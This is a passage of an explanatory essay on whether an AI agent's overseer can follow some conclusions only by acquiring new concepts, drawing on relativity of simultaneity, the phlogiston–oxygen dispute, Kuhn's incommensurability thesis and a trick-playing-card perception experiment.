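# When understanding a conclusion requires new concepts, not a longer explanation

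## When a longer explanation is not enough

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task over many steps without a person directing each one. When the task matters, the agent usually works under an overseer, the person who must approve, correct or veto what it does. If the overseer doubts one of the agent's conclusions, the agent has to defer and can only explain its conclusion. If the overseer still does not follow, the usual advice is to go slower, start further back and fill in what the first explanation skipped. This assumes that a long enough explanation can bring a patient listener to any conclusion. Philosophers of science, psychologists and physics teachers argued over that assumption long before AI agents existed, because people who share a language sometimes fail to understand one another for years.

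Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on reasoning and AI risk, gave a well-known defence of this advice in his 2007 blog post *Expecting Short Inferential Distances*. He argued that people badly underestimate how much background their listeners lack, and he attributed this to evolution. In a band of at most 200 hunter-gatherers, everyone knew roughly the same things, and whoever found an oasis only had to say where it was. A scientific conclusion today may be a hundred steps from anything the public already knows, yet explainers go back one step when they need to go back two or more. A biologist can persuade a physicist by calling evolution the simplest explanation, because physicists learn to give simplicity great weight, but most other people would find the remark only mildly interesting. The explainer therefore has to start from what the audience already accepts and build from there. Yudkowsky's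 evolutionary story is a guess, and he offered no data for it, but the need to build from shared background does not depend on it.

Inferential distance, the term that grew out of this, means how much a listener must learn before an argument makes sense to them. LessWrong's *inferential distance*, a short entry on the forum that hosts the post, measures it in the "steps or concepts" that one person must share before the other can understand the point. It matters whether a new concept is just another step. If it is, patience will close every gap. If some concepts can't be reached by any series of steps from the ones the listener already has, the distance metaphor breaks down.

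### Four reasons for not following

Even when an agent is right, its overseer may fail to follow its answer, for quite different reasons. This is separate from understanding the answer and disliking it.

An overseer may not understand an agent's conclusion because they lack a fact. For example, an agent may want to shut down a pump because it has a record of a pressure gauge that failed overnight. The overseer doesn't know about the failure and sees no reason for the shutdown, but one sentence from the agent would explain it.

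Or the argument may have too many steps. An overseer can accept each of four hundred steps and still lose track of the argument, or run out of time. More explanation can make this worse. More time helps, and so does a better arrangement of the steps or a computer that checks them.

A listener may also lack a concept that can be defined from concepts they already have. Someone who has never met the word "half-life" cannot follow a sentence that contains it, but if they know what a sample, a half and radioactive decay are, a definition lets them carry on. In this report, "added steps" means further explanation that uses only concepts the listener already has, or new terms defined from them.

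The remaining reason is a concept that clashes with the ones the listener already holds. This listener has the word, or thinks so, and its present meaning gets in the way. What has to change is their conceptual framework, the set of linked concepts with which they sort, describe and reason about a subject. Reconceptualization is a change in that framework itself, as opposed to a change in beliefs stated within it. (The philosopher Thomas Kuhn had a related gap between whole theories in mind when he called them incommensurable.)

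A missing concept and a clashing one can look alike. In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) describe a classic finding about young children who watch someone pour equal amounts of liquid into a short, wide glass and a tall, thin one. The children then believe that the tall glass holds more. Rane and colleagues explain this by saying that the child lacks the adult's concept of volume. But a child who is told that volume is how much liquid there is will presumably agree and still point to the taller glass, because the child already judges "how much" by height. On that reading, the child has a concept that clashes with the adult's. Rane and colleagues are worried about AI systems, which may use a person's words without the person's concepts, as when one image classifier attached the label "wolf" to the snow behind the wolves. How to make an AI report in its overseer's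 own concepts is a separate research problem.

### "Prime" and "simultaneous"

A prime number is a whole number greater than 1 that no whole number divides except 1 and itself. This is what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a stipulative definition, one that gives a word its meaning. Logicians usually hold such definitions to two criteria, which the encyclopedia's *Notes to Definitions* names eliminability and conservativeness. Eliminability requires that every sentence containing the new word have an equivalent sentence without it. Conservativeness requires that the new word create no inconsistency and make nothing provable in the old vocabulary that was not provable before.

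You can state the theorem that there is no largest prime without the word "prime": whatever whole number you pick, there is a larger one that is not the product of two smaller whole numbers. Anyone who can multiply can understand that, and you can rewrite the proof line by line in the same way. The word shortens the explanation but doesn't let you explain anything you couldn't explain without it.

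Even definitions that only shorten an explanation can matter a lot, though. In a chain of twenty definitions where each one after the first uses the previous one twice, writing out the twentieth in the original vocabulary takes more than half a million copies of the first. A listener who refuses the new words could in principle expand them all, but in practice the resulting argument would have too many steps to follow.

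"Simultaneous" behaves differently. In Newton's physics, whether two events happen at the same time does not depend on how an observer moves. Lefever and Székely (2017), in *Comparing Classical and Relativistic Kinematics in First-Order Logic*, wrote out classical and relativistic motion as two lists of axioms, with seven in common. The classical list adds that the time between any two events is the same for all inertial observers, those who are not accelerating. The list for special relativity, Einstein's 1905 theory, instead adds that light travels at the same speed in every direction for every inertial observer. If an observer chases a flash of light at speed v, the classical axiom implies that the flash draws away from that observer at c − v, where c is the speed of light. The relativistic axiom gives c, so both axioms can hold only if no inertial observer moves relative to another.

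A standard teaching example shows the clash with "simultaneous" itself. This is the version that Scherr, Shaffer and Vokos built for their students in *The challenge of changing deeply-held student beliefs about the relativity of simultaneity*. Sparks strike both ends of a moving train. Alan, who stands on the ground midway between the scorch marks, receives the light of both sparks together, so for him the sparks were simultaneous. Beth stands at the middle of the train and is moving towards the place where the front spark struck, so its light reaches her before the light from the rear. Everyone must agree on that order, since both arrivals happen where Beth is standing. Beth is equally far from the two ends of her train, and light covers both halves at the same speed, so for her the front spark came first.

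A listener who keeps Newton's concept of simultaneity must now conclude that the two sparks both were and were not simultaneous. Adding steps to the explanation doesn't help, because every step that relies on the old concept leads to the same contradiction. The listener has to give up the idea that "simultaneous" relates two events alone. In relativity it relates two events and a reference frame, the system of rulers and synchronized clocks at rest with respect to an observer. We can't add this meaning to Newtonian time by definition, as we add "prime" to arithmetic, because the word already has a different meaning there.

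In *Student understanding of time in special relativity*, Scherr, Shaffer and Vokos worked with about 800 students at three universities. In their main question, two volcanoes, Mount Rainier and Mount Hood, stand 300 km apart and erupt at the same time for a seismologist halfway between them. A spacecraft flying from Rainier towards Hood at 0.8c is directly over Rainier when it erupts. The students had to say which volcano erupts first in the spacecraft's frame. The answer is Hood, by a little over a thousandth of a second. After ordinary teaching, about 10% of 73 introductory honours students and about 25% of 93 advanced undergraduates answered correctly. The usual wrong answer was Rainier, on the grounds that its light reaches the pilot first.

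To check whether students had merely misread the question, Scherr and colleagues wrote a version stating that all observers correct for the travel time of light, and put it on a qualifying examination for physics doctoral students. Seven of 23 answered correctly. In interviews, four of seven students also judged simultaneity by when the light arrived. When the interviewer reminded them of the correction, they made the opposite mistake, concluding that the pilot would find the eruptions simultaneous after correcting for the travel time. One graduate student called the relativity of simultaneity "this local thing".

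These students treated a concept that conflicted with their existing ones as if it could be defined in terms of them. They took "simultaneity is relative" to mean that signals reach different people at different times, which Newton could have accepted. This reading was clear and consistent with the rest of their framework, so many would sincerely have said they understood if asked. An overseer could misread a new concept in the same way and sincerely report understanding it.

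To deal with this, Scherr and colleagues wrote two tutorials, about two hours of work, that led students through the train example. At first many students saw no paradox. So the tutorial gave Beth a tape player that starts when the front light arrives and stops when the rear light arrives, and that never plays if the two arrive together. Students worked out that it plays for Alan and concluded that it does not play for Beth. Some accepted two realities rather than give up the idea that time is the same for everyone. In a variant, depending on when the light arrives, Beth's hat either stays on her head or blows off the train for Alan to pick up and wear. One student cautiously answered that there would be two hats when Alan and Beth met again.

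After the tutorials, 50% of introductory students and 55% of advanced undergraduates answered the volcano question correctly. In a companion question, students had only to say whether an assistant at rest on the ground at the foot of Rainier would agree with the seismologist about the timing. Correct answers to that question rose from 30% to 85% among introductory students and from 40% to 85% among advanced undergraduates. Answering it requires the concept of a reference frame, which a teacher can define with clocks, rulers and helpers. The volcano question also requires the new concept of simultaneity. One would expect a gap between the scores if that concept clashes with what students already think and the concept of a reference frame does not. The volcano question also takes more steps, though, which may account for part of the gap.

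### The strong claim and the weak claim

The strong claim is that some conclusions can be reached only by changing concepts. The weak claim is that a listener could reach them with the old concepts, but more slowly. If only the weak claim is true, an overseer with enough time, or with a reliable way to check a very long argument, never strictly needs new concepts. Relativity is a rather poor example of the strong claim, even though it may seem that no number of added steps could have brought a Newtonian to it.

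In 1976 the physicist John Bell proposed teaching relativity using only one reference frame. *On Bell's Dynamical Route to Special Relativity* (Strauch, 2025) works through the calculation. It models an atom as an electron circling a nucleus that is gently accelerated to speed v, and computes the electric and magnetic forces on the electron with one observer's rulers and clocks throughout. The circular orbit flattens along the direction of motion by the factor √(1 − v²/c²), and each revolution takes longer by the inverse of that factor. At 0.8c, the orbit shrinks to 60% of its original width in that direction and a revolution takes about 1.67 times as long. A listener who still thinks of time as Newtonian can follow every step and learn that moving objects contract and moving clocks run slow. FitzGerald had suggested the contraction by 1889, and Larmor described the flattened orbits in 1900,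 before Einstein's 1905 paper.

However, the calculation needs the relativistic formula for momentum, which Planck derived in 1906 from Einstein's principles. Lorentz and Poincaré, who worked within the older picture of an ether (a medium that carries light), needed many extra assumptions; Strauch notes that one historian counted eleven. So a defender of the strong claim can say that the calculation still relies indirectly on the new concept. Strauch replies that a more recent argument derives the formula from the requirement that the centre of mass of a closed system at rest stays put, which seems far less like assuming relativity.

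Lefever and Székely prove a more general result. Suppose a classical observer moving through the ether sends a flash of light at t₀, receives its reflection from a distant event at t₂, and records the event in a logbook at the midpoint, (t₀ + t₂)/2. To a Newtonian the midpoint is an odd choice, since the light moves at different speeds relative to the observer on the way out and on the way back. But with one correction, slowing the observer's clock by √(1 − v²/c²), the logbooks satisfy all the axioms of special relativity. Those axioms, read as statements about the logbooks, are then theorems of classical kinematics. Adding an ether frame to special relativity makes the two theories equivalent, meaning that each can be translated into the other and back without loss. A Newtonian can therefore define "simultaneous in Beth's logbook", just as one defines "prime", and prove that the front spark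 comes first in Beth's logbook. The contradiction arose from giving the old word "simultaneous" a new meaning, and using a new term avoids it.

This Newtonian still believes that one frame keeps the real time and that Beth's logbook is systematically off. Relativity has no privileged frame, but the Newtonian will find it hard to give theirs up, because the v in their correction is a speed relative to the ether. Without the ether, the new word loses its definition. Similarly, Lorentz and Poincaré had most of the equations but stayed attached to the ether after 1905. Brown and Pooley (2001) report in *The origin of the spacetime metric* that Bell thought one could teach in Lorentz's manner without accepting Lorentz's philosophy.

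Whether the strong claim holds depends on what "reaching the conclusion" means. If it means predicting what every clock and ruler will show, the old concepts are enough and the strong claim fails for relativity. If it means giving up the idea of one real time, a longer explanation can take the listener as far as the last step, but it is unclear whether that step is an ordinary change of belief or a change of concept. An overseer who just has to approve an action will often need only the predictions. The logical result is also limited, because a translation may exist that no human would have the patience to follow.

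The weak claim has better support here. Strauch quotes a physics teacher who thinks the one-frame route is probably unsuitable as a replacement in most courses, because students would need a fairly sophisticated grasp of electromagnetism before they could derive the slowing of a clock. Bell called it "the longer road" and recommended it for the familiarity it gives. These are teachers' opinions, and a timed comparison would be better evidence.

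An experiment could test these claims by randomly splitting people who hold the old concept into two groups. One group would get only added steps, as many as they ask for, while the other would spend the same number of hours but learn the new concept first. Both groups would then solve unfamiliar problems and answer questions that show whether they still hold the old concept. If the weak claim is right, the added-steps group should lag at first, then catch up while keeping the old concept. If the strong claim is right, that group should level off however many hours it gets, and the few who succeed should turn out to have changed concepts. The strong claim is easier to refute, because one person who understands the conclusion and demonstrably still holds the old concept would refute it for that conclusion. No number of failures would refute the weak claim, because a better explanation might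 still work.

The tutorial results do not settle whether a longer explanation would be enough, because Scherr and colleagues compared their two hours of tutorials with ordinary lectures, not with two extra hours of good explanation. They were still convinced that students have to work through the contradiction themselves, and that a teacher achieves little by resolving it for them.

Nobody can assign listeners at random in historical cases, so poor writing, plain error and social resistance can all be mistaken for a gap in concepts. One useful sign is whether opponents could state the new conclusion correctly and draw its consequences while still rejecting it. If they could, they understood the concepts and resisted for other reasons. Another sign is whether people came round just after more argument in the old terms or just after learning to work in the new ones.

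## Phlogiston, oxygen and the limits of translation between theories

We can look for both signs in late eighteenth-century chemistry, because its rival camps argued for some twenty years over what happens when something burns. Kuhn made their dispute one of his main examples of theories without a common language. To judge whether he was right, we need some working knowledge of the losing theory, phlogiston.

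### How to think with phlogiston

The German physician Georg Ernst Stahl gave the theory its standard form in the early 1700s. He held that every combustible body contains a substance named phlogiston and gives it off as it burns. Charcoal leaves little ash because it is nearly all phlogiston. A candle in a sealed jar goes out because the air in the jar has taken up all the phlogiston it can hold. Metals contain phlogiston too. If you heat a metal in air, its phlogiston escapes and leaves a dull powder, which chemists called a calx. Rust is the calx of iron. Smelting reverses the process. When you heat the calx with charcoal, phlogiston passes from the charcoal into the calx and turns it back into shining metal.

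These few rules are enough to predict that if a candle goes out when the air is full of phlogiston, it should burn best in air that has the least. In 1774 the English minister and chemist Joseph Priestley heated the red calx of mercury, collected the gas, and found that a candle burned in it with unusual vigour. He named the gas dephlogisticated air, meaning air that had lost its phlogiston and could therefore take in much more.

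Phlogiston theory had difficulty explaining why a calx weighs more than the metal it came from. According to *The Hidden History of Phlogiston*, by the philosopher of science Hasok Chang, only a few chemists explained this by giving phlogiston a negative weight. The more reasonable explanation was that a metal takes in something from the air as it loses its phlogiston.

In Paris, Antoine-Laurent Lavoisier explained burning without phlogiston, in a theory that he began to form in 1772 and published as a textbook in 1789. He held that a burning body combines with oxygen, which is why the products weigh more. He thought that oxygen gas consisted of an "oxygen base" joined to caloric, a fluid of heat. When something burns, the base joins the fuel and the caloric escapes as heat. Light and caloric stood at the top of his table of simple substances, those that chemists could not break down any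 further. Lavoisier and the phlogiston chemists therefore both believed that burning releases an invisible substance, but they disagreed about whether it came from the fuel or the air.

As a result they sorted the same jars and powders differently.

| What is in the jar | For a phlogiston chemist | For Lavoisier |
|---|---|---|
| Iron | Calx joined to phlogiston | A simple substance |
| Rust | Iron without its phlogiston (and, for Cavendish, with water added) | Iron joined to oxygen |
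| Water | A simple substance | Hydrogen joined to oxygen |
| Inflammable air (hydrogen gas) | Phlogiston itself (Priestley in 1783), or water joined to phlogiston (Cavendish in 1784) | Hydrogen joined to caloric |
| Dephlogisticated air (oxygen gas) | Air without phlogiston (Priestley), or water without phlogiston (Cavendish) | Oxygen base joined to caloric |

### Translating a sentence from 1784

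Henry Cavendish, an English chemist, exploded inflammable air with dephlogisticated air and got water. Lavoisier concluded that water is a compound of the two gases, but Cavendish concluded that both gases already contain water. He thought inflammable air was water with too much phlogiston and dephlogisticated air was water with too little, so when they combined, the surplus made up the shortage, leaving plain water. He therefore wrote in 1784 that "adding dephlogisticated air to a body" has the same result as taking away the body's phlogiston and giving it water.

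A follower of Lavoisier who wanted to restate Cavendish's claim would need to translate "dephlogisticated air" and "phlogiston". The first seems easy, since a jar of dephlogisticated air is a jar of oxygen gas. The second is harder. One might try "hydrogen", so that the claim becomes that adding oxygen to a body has the same result as removing its hydrogen and adding water. The masses balance: in round modern figures, 18 grams of water less 2 grams of hydrogen is 16 grams of oxygen. Lavoisier showed as much when he passed steam over hot metal and got a calx and hydrogen. But Cavendish wrote about the *body's* phlogiston, and iron contains no hydrogen, so the hydrogen must come from the steam. The substitution also fails for Cavendish's account of inflammable air as water joined to phlogiston, which would become "hydrogen is water joined to hydrogen".

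One might instead translate "losing phlogiston" as "combining with oxygen". This works well for most of what Stahl's followers said about metals. A rusting nail that "loses its phlogiston" combines with oxygen, and smelting reverses the process. Cavendish's sentence, however, becomes "adding oxygen to a body has the same result as combining it with oxygen and giving it water", and nothing in the first half corresponds to the water.

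Or one could replace Cavendish's word "phlogiston" with its meaning in ordinary words, "the substance that burning bodies give off". That is probably the most faithful version. But Lavoisier believed that no such substance exists, so for him the sentence would be about nothing, even though Cavendish knew how to make the gas in question and what it would do.

Chemists at the time made mistakes with such substitutions. In 1774 Carl Wilhelm Scheele treated muriatic acid (hydrochloric acid) with a manganese ore and got a poisonous yellow-green gas, which he named dephlogisticated muriatic acid. As Chang recounts, Lavoisier's followers insisted that it was "oxygenated" muriatic acid. The gas was chlorine, which contains no oxygen. Hydrochloric acid consists of hydrogen and chlorine, so "without hydrogen" would have been the right translation of "dephlogisticated" here, though it fails for rusting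 iron.

In 1978 the philosopher Philip Kitcher suggested asking what a speaker was talking about each time they used a word, instead of looking for a single translation of it. In his example, Priestley's phrase "dephlogisticated air" referred to oxygen when he described how a candle burned in his jar, but to nothing when he meant air that had lost its phlogiston. On the same approach, "phlogiston" would refer to hydrogen in some of Priestley's laboratory reports, where he was describing a gas in front of him, and to nothing in his general remarks about why things burn.

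Kitcher's proposal explains how chemists with a false theory could say so many true things, and it allows us to compare their claims with Lavoisier's. But it does not give a fixed translation for each term, so someone who already knows both kinds of chemistry has to decide what the speaker had in mind each time a term is used. This is hardest for sentences that report and theorize at once, such as Cavendish's.

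### What Kuhn and Feyerabend claimed

The word "incommensurable" comes from geometry, where no unit of length fits a whole number of times into both the side and the diagonal of a square. Kuhn and the philosopher Paul Feyerabend each applied it to scientific theories in 1962. Kindi (2019) writes in *A Reconsideration of the Relation Between Kuhnian Incommensurability and Translation* that, before then, people supposed that scientific texts were easy to translate and that only literature was hard.

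Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* used "incommensurability" for three kinds of difference between rival schools, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories*. First, the schools disagree about which problems a theory has to solve and what counts as solving them. Stahl's followers could explain why metals resemble one another by saying that they all contain phlogiston. Lavoisier, who thought each metal was a simple substance, had no such explanation, and chemists stopped asking the question for a long time. Second, the schools use the same words, such as "element" and "compound", with different meanings. Third, they perceive different things, which Kuhn compared to a gestalt shift. He wrote that Lavoisier saw oxygen where Priestley had seen dephlogisticated air.

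Feyerabend made a narrower but stronger claim about meaning. He held that a theory fixes the meaning of even the plainest observation report. "The ball fell down" means to an Aristotelian that the ball went towards its natural place, and to a Newtonian that gravity pulled it towards the centre of the earth. If so, predictions from the two theories can neither agree with nor contradict each other, because they are about different things even when they use the same words. Feyerabend called such theories deductively disjoint. He allowed that one person may use both sets of concepts on different occasions, but not in the same argument.

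Feyerabend's examples included Newtonian and relativistic length and time. His claim looks too strong there, because Lefever and Székely's logbooks do establish logical relations between the two theories. He could object that time in a logbook is not what Einstein meant by time, but the theories' predictions can now be compared.

Kuhn moved towards a more modest claim. In *The Road Since Structure*, Kuhn (1990) limited incommensurability to kind terms, which are words for kinds of things, such as "dog", "gold" or "planet". He argued that two kinds may share members only if one contains the other, as "mammal" contains "dog". He called this the no-overlap principle. Nothing is both a dog and a cat, for example. If we found an animal that was both, we would have to redraw part of the classification rather than just add a word for it.

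Ptolemy, the ancient astronomer who put the earth at the centre, counted Mars and the sun as planets but not the earth, while Copernicus counted Mars and the earth but not the sun. The two kinds of planet overlap, but neither contains the other. If one vocabulary included both, Mars would belong to a kind of body that goes round the earth and to a kind that goes round the sun, and a speaker would have reason to expect it to do both. The word "simultaneous" produced the same sort of clash on Beth's train. In Kuhn's view, Ptolemy's vocabulary cannot express the sentence "planets travel around the sun".

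Kuhn's chemical example in *Dubbing and Redubbing* is "water". In 1750, he writes, chemists distinguished substances mainly by whether they were solid, liquid or gaseous. They considered water an element and essentially liquid, and for some of them "water" meant liquid in general. This older kind overlaps with H₂O, but neither contains the other, because the older kind excludes ice and includes other liquids. Chemists came to think only in the 1780s that one substance could exist in all three states. Kuhn maintains that without this change nobody could have discovered that water is a compound of two gases.

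If Kuhn is right, this conclusion needed new concepts. But Lavoisier's side does not seem to have been the only one to change its concept of water. Cavendish, who remained a phlogiston chemist, thought that both of his gases were water in altered form, so he too must have given up the idea that water has to be liquid. He and Lavoisier could at least share that concept while disagreeing about what water consists of.

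### Is untranslatability even possible?

In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Donald Davidson (1974) asked what evidence could ever show that other people have a system of concepts we cannot translate, and he thought the idea made little sense. To credit someone with a definite belief, we need to know what their words mean. If we can translate nothing they utter, we have no good reason to think they are using a language at all. It doesn't help to imagine that we can translate Saturnian and the Saturnians can translate Plutonian, which we can't. We could know that the Saturnians are translating Plutonian only by relying on our own translation of Saturnian. Davidson also pointed out that Kuhn describes the old theories brilliantly in "our post-revolutionary idiom", and suggested that Kuhn's scientists, who supposedly live in different worlds, may be "only words apart".

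Davidson's objection seems right against the claim that translation fails totally, but Kuhn's later claim concerns only a few connected words within a shared language. Sankey (2006), in *Incommensurability*, uses this narrower claim to answer Davidson. Priestley and Lavoisier agreed about jars, candles, flames and weights, and a historian can use this common vocabulary to discuss the words they disagreed about.

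Davidson's argument about partial failures of translation is harder to answer. We can only interpret a speaker by assuming that he agrees with us about most things. Where disagreement remains, we may attribute it to a false belief or to a different meaning, and nothing he says settles which it is. Did Priestley, who said that metals contain phlogiston, have a mistaken belief about metals or a different concept of metal? If that question has no answer, the line between changing one's beliefs and changing one's conceptual framework is blurred at best. The distinction can still be useful, though. The same tutorials taught Scherr and colleagues' students reference frames more successfully than simultaneity, whether we say the students had a stubborn belief about time or a stubborn concept of it.

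In *Kuhn's Incommensurability Thesis*, the philosopher Moti Mizrahi asks whether anyone has given a good argument for the thesis, setting aside whether it is coherent. He takes Kuhn to infer that concepts conflict from the fact that a word changes what it refers to, and replies that this does not follow. "Kid" means a young goat in zoology and a child in everyday speech, yet the two uses don't conflict. This is a weak objection to the no-overlap principle because no child is a goat, while Kuhn's examples depend on kinds that share some of their members.

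His point about phlogiston is better. Stahl's followers could have said that a metal loses phlogiston and gains oxygen as it turns into calx, which would have explained the gain in weight. Many chemists did more or less that. Chang reports the historian Douglas Allchin's finding that they used oxygen to account for weights and kept phlogiston for what we would call energy. Kuhn might reply that these chemists kept the two vocabularies for separate jobs, as he says one must. Still, nobody had to give up phlogiston to understand what oxygen does. Chang grants that the two camps judged theories by different standards, but finds it more debatable whether there was any important difference of meaning.

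Other philosophers have found that much of phlogiston theory survived. In *Reconstructing Scientific Theory Change by Means of Frames*, Schurz and Votsis compare the two classifications and find substantial structural continuity. *Structural realism versus standard scientific realism* (2011) similarly concludes that phlogiston chemists got the causal structure of the world partly right and that some of their central terms referred to something. The table above shows this continuity, since rusting and smelting are opposite processes in both columns.

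Mizrahi also argues that a few striking examples can't support a general thesis about scientific change. He offers a contrasting example, the anastomoses, which are small connections between arteries and veins that anatomists in the tradition of the ancient physician Galen had described. William Harvey, who discovered the circulation of the blood, looked for them and reported in 1648 that neither he nor anyone else had ever seen them. After Harvey's death, Marcello Malpighi found them with a microscope in the lungs of frogs. The old concept had gone out of use, then fitted into the new theory without any change in how things were sorted into kinds. Mizrahi says this one case refutes nothing and only shows how easily someone could have picked other examples and reached the opposite conclusion.

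Mizrahi's opponents can fall back on the weaker claim that only some revolutions involve incommensurable theories. He answers that the thesis then explains and predicts nothing. The weaker claim is acceptable if we are asking only whether any conclusion requires new concepts, since one clear case would be enough. But an overseer would want to know beforehand which of an agent's conclusions require new concepts, and the weaker claim doesn't help with that.

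### Learning without translating

If part of an old theory really cannot be translated, how do historians come to understand it and write about it in modern English? The philosopher Hilary Putnam thought this problem was fatal to the claim that such theories are untranslatable. He wrote that it is totally incoherent to say that Galileo's notions are incommensurable with ours and then describe them at length.

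In *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability*, Kuhn (1983) replied that a person may be able to learn a language without being able to translate it into their own. He restated the claim he shared with Feyerabend as the claim that not all the terms of one theory can be defined in the vocabulary of the other. This does not imply that a person cannot learn those terms. Sankey (1991), in *Incommensurability, Translation and Understanding*, defended the reply by pointing out that translation is a relation between two languages, whereas understanding is a relation between a person and one language. Small children understand their mother tongue without translating it from anything, and people who grow up with two languages understand both directly.

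Kuhn wrote that the process "produces bilinguals, not translators". He had experienced this himself as a graduate student in the 1940s, when parts of Aristotle's physics seemed absurd to him until he realized that the word we translate as "motion" covered growth, decay and other changes as well as movement from place to place. Instead of finding a better English word, he learned to read "motion" in Aristotle's way, and he had to remember to stop doing so when he went back to modern physics.

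A bilingual has to remember at every moment which vocabulary is in use, and conversation goes wrong when someone slips. Kuhn says a speaker can add the old words to the new language, but only if they stay in a separate compartment. The Newtonian who works with Beth's logbook keeps the old words separate in this way.

Kuhn argues in *Dubbing and Redubbing* that one good explanation won't work, because scientific terms come in clusters and definitions play almost no part in how people learn them. A physics student learns "force" and "mass" together with Newton's laws, by seeing the words used in one situation after another, including some where a word seems to apply but doesn't. A single example is seldom enough. Similarly, in Stahl's chemistry, a metal is a calx with phlogiston in it, and phlogiston is what charcoal gives to a calx, so nobody can learn one of these terms completely before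 the others.

Two people may also learn a cluster by different routes. One student takes Newton's second law as part of what "mass" means and regards the law of gravity as a discovery. Another does the reverse. They agree about every ordinary case and notice no difference until an observation conflicts with the theory, when each thinks a different law is open to revision. An overseer and an AI agent could be in the same position. Years of agreement about routine decisions would not show that they shared the concepts that matter in an unusual one.

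Kuhn based all this on his reading of old texts and his memory of being taught, and he reported no measurements of how people learn. The philosopher Peter Achinstein raises an objection, which Sankey discusses. If theories were incommensurable, Achinstein says, a newcomer would have to learn each one as a child learns to speak, by watching scientists in the laboratory. But in practice, teachers explain at least some of the terms in words the learner already knows. Phlogiston seems to support his objection. A modern reader can learn enough of Stahl's chemistry from a page of ordinary English to predict what a candle will do in a sealed jar, and "the substance that burning bodies give off" defines phlogiston in familiar words.

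Sankey answers that a shared language makes the new terms easier to learn, but that some of them may have no equivalent in it. He doesn't name a chemical term that lacks one. Perhaps "phlogiston" has an equivalent and "phlogisticated water" does not, or perhaps the second only takes longer to explain. In either case, Kuhn's account implies that the listener has to practise by working through several cases, making mistakes and being corrected. If so, an overseer who has only read an explanation of an agent's new concept, even an excellent one, will often be unable to use the concept competently.

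### Kirwan, who gave in

The Irish chemist Richard Kirwan published a defence of phlogiston in 1787. Lavoisier's circle published a French translation the following year with their own refutations added. In 1789 Kirwan reissued the book in English with those refutations and his replies, so each side could read the other's arguments in detail.

Kirwan understood the new chemistry well enough to attack it on its own terms. One of his targets was Lavoisier's table of the affinities of oxygen, which ranked substances by how readily oxygen combines with them, and Lavoisier had to defend it. Finding faults in such a table requires reasoning about oxygen in more or less the way its author did. Kirwan therefore passes the test of whether opponents could state the conclusion and draw its consequences.

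His own theory then ran into difficulties. To explain the weight of a calx, he supposed that it contained water or "fixed air" (carbon dioxide), and that oxygen and hydrogen combine to form one or the other depending on the temperature. But experiments showed that a calx gives off no fixed air at any temperature unless it contains carbon as an impurity. He abandoned phlogiston in 1791, about twenty years after Lavoisier had started.

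Kitcher thinks Kirwan was right to give up phlogiston and that the rest of the dispute went the same way. Chang disagrees about the rest. He says the difficulties were in Kirwan's version of the theory, and that Cavendish's had none because in it hydrogen and oxygen always make water. On either account, the evidence against Kirwan was a finding about a gas that both camps knew how to collect and weigh, and by then he had been able to reason in Lavoisier's terms for years. We can't tell just from his giving up why he did so, and being one of the last well-known defenders of phlogiston can't have been pleasant.

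### Priestley, who did not

In 1783 Priestley still believed that inflammable air was phlogiston itself. He reasoned that, if so, a calx heated in the gas should absorb it and turn back into metal. He put lead calx into a vessel of inflammable air that stood over water and heated the calx with a large burning lens. The gas disappeared and lead formed, as he had predicted.

Lavoisier interpreted the result the opposite way. He reasoned that the calx must have lost weight in becoming lead, so it had given up oxygen, which must have combined with the inflammable air to form water. Priestley had missed this water because his vessel already stood over water. He repeated the experiment over mercury and found it. He then adopted Cavendish's version of the phlogiston theory, in which inflammable air contains water from the start.

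Priestley seems to have understood his opponent's prediction, tested it fairly and found a way to accommodate the result. This evidence is not conclusive, since Cavendish's theory implied the same thing, and Chang thinks it more likely that Cavendish's work prompted the repetition. Priestley's later experiments are stronger evidence. In 1802 he reported that he could not break up water with Volta's new battery if the water had no air dissolved in it. If water is a compound of two gases, a current ought to separate them whether or not the water contains air. Priestley presumably recognized this implication and was trying to refute it.

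Kuhn called Priestley unreasonable for holding out so long, but he did not accuse him of misunderstanding either. He added that there is no point at which resistance becomes illogical. The political scientist Howard Margolis came closer to diagnosing conceptual trouble. He argued that chemists had a habit of thinking that something must leave a body when it burns, and that this habit blocked a step that was not logically difficult. The habit is understandable, since a log burns down to ash. Chang objects that Margolis makes the step look easier than it was by leaving out caloric. Lavoisier held that the heat of combustion came from oxygen *gas* as it gave up its caloric, yet gunpowder burns without any air, using oxygen that is already in a solid. Claude-Louis Berthollet, later one of Lavoisier's closest allies, raised that problem. Burning carbon also gives off plenty of heat, although its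 product is a gas, which should have kept its caloric.

Others dissented for their own reasons. Chang lists 24 chemists and other men of science who resisted Lavoisier, tried to stay neutral or launched new attacks on him, among them James Watt and the young Humphry Davy. The list somewhat overstates the opposition, since three of the 24 died before Lavoisier's 1789 textbook came out. Age may account for part of the resistance (the sociologist H. Gilman McCann collected data on that), but not for Davy's, since he was born in 1778.

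Neither Kirwan nor Priestley seems to have lacked the concepts to follow Lavoisier. Priestley had his opponents' writings, repeated their experiments and answered them for about twenty years. He wanted them to account for the results he thought they were ignoring, and a better explanation of what they meant by "oxygen" would not have done that.

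## Trick playing cards, matchstick puzzles and understanding as a sudden shift

Kuhn compared a change of theory to a gestalt shift, a sudden change in how someone sees the same thing as a whole. In the usual example, a line drawing looks like a duck until the viewer notices that the duck's bill could be a rabbit's ears. If coming to understand a new theory is like this, an explainer might add steps for hours with no effect and then succeed with a single remark. Kuhn cited an experiment with playing cards to support the comparison.

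### Red spades and black hearts

Bruner and Postman (1949), in *On the Perception of Incongruity*, showed playing cards to 28 students at Harvard and Radcliffe. Each student saw five cards, of which between one and four had the wrong colour, such as a red six of spades or a black four of hearts. They used a tachistoscope, a device that displays a picture for a set fraction of a second. Each card came up three times for 10 milliseconds, three times for 30, and so on up to one second, until the student had named it correctly twice in a row. After every showing, students reported everything they had seen.

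The students needed 28 milliseconds on average to recognize an ordinary card and 114 to recognize a trick card. They recognized every ordinary card by 350 milliseconds, but even with one second they could not recognize about a tenth of the trick cards.

All but one of the students saw at least one trick card as a normal card. Faced with a red six of spades, a student might report with some assurance that it was the six of spades or the six of hearts, correcting either the colour or the suit. When a spade or a club was red, half the students saw a colour somewhere in between, reporting purple, rusty black, olive drab or black in red light. Sixteen students at some point became too confused to make out what they would easily have seen on an ordinary card. One of them, shown a red spade for 300 milliseconds at a time, complained, "I'm not even sure now what a spade looks like!"

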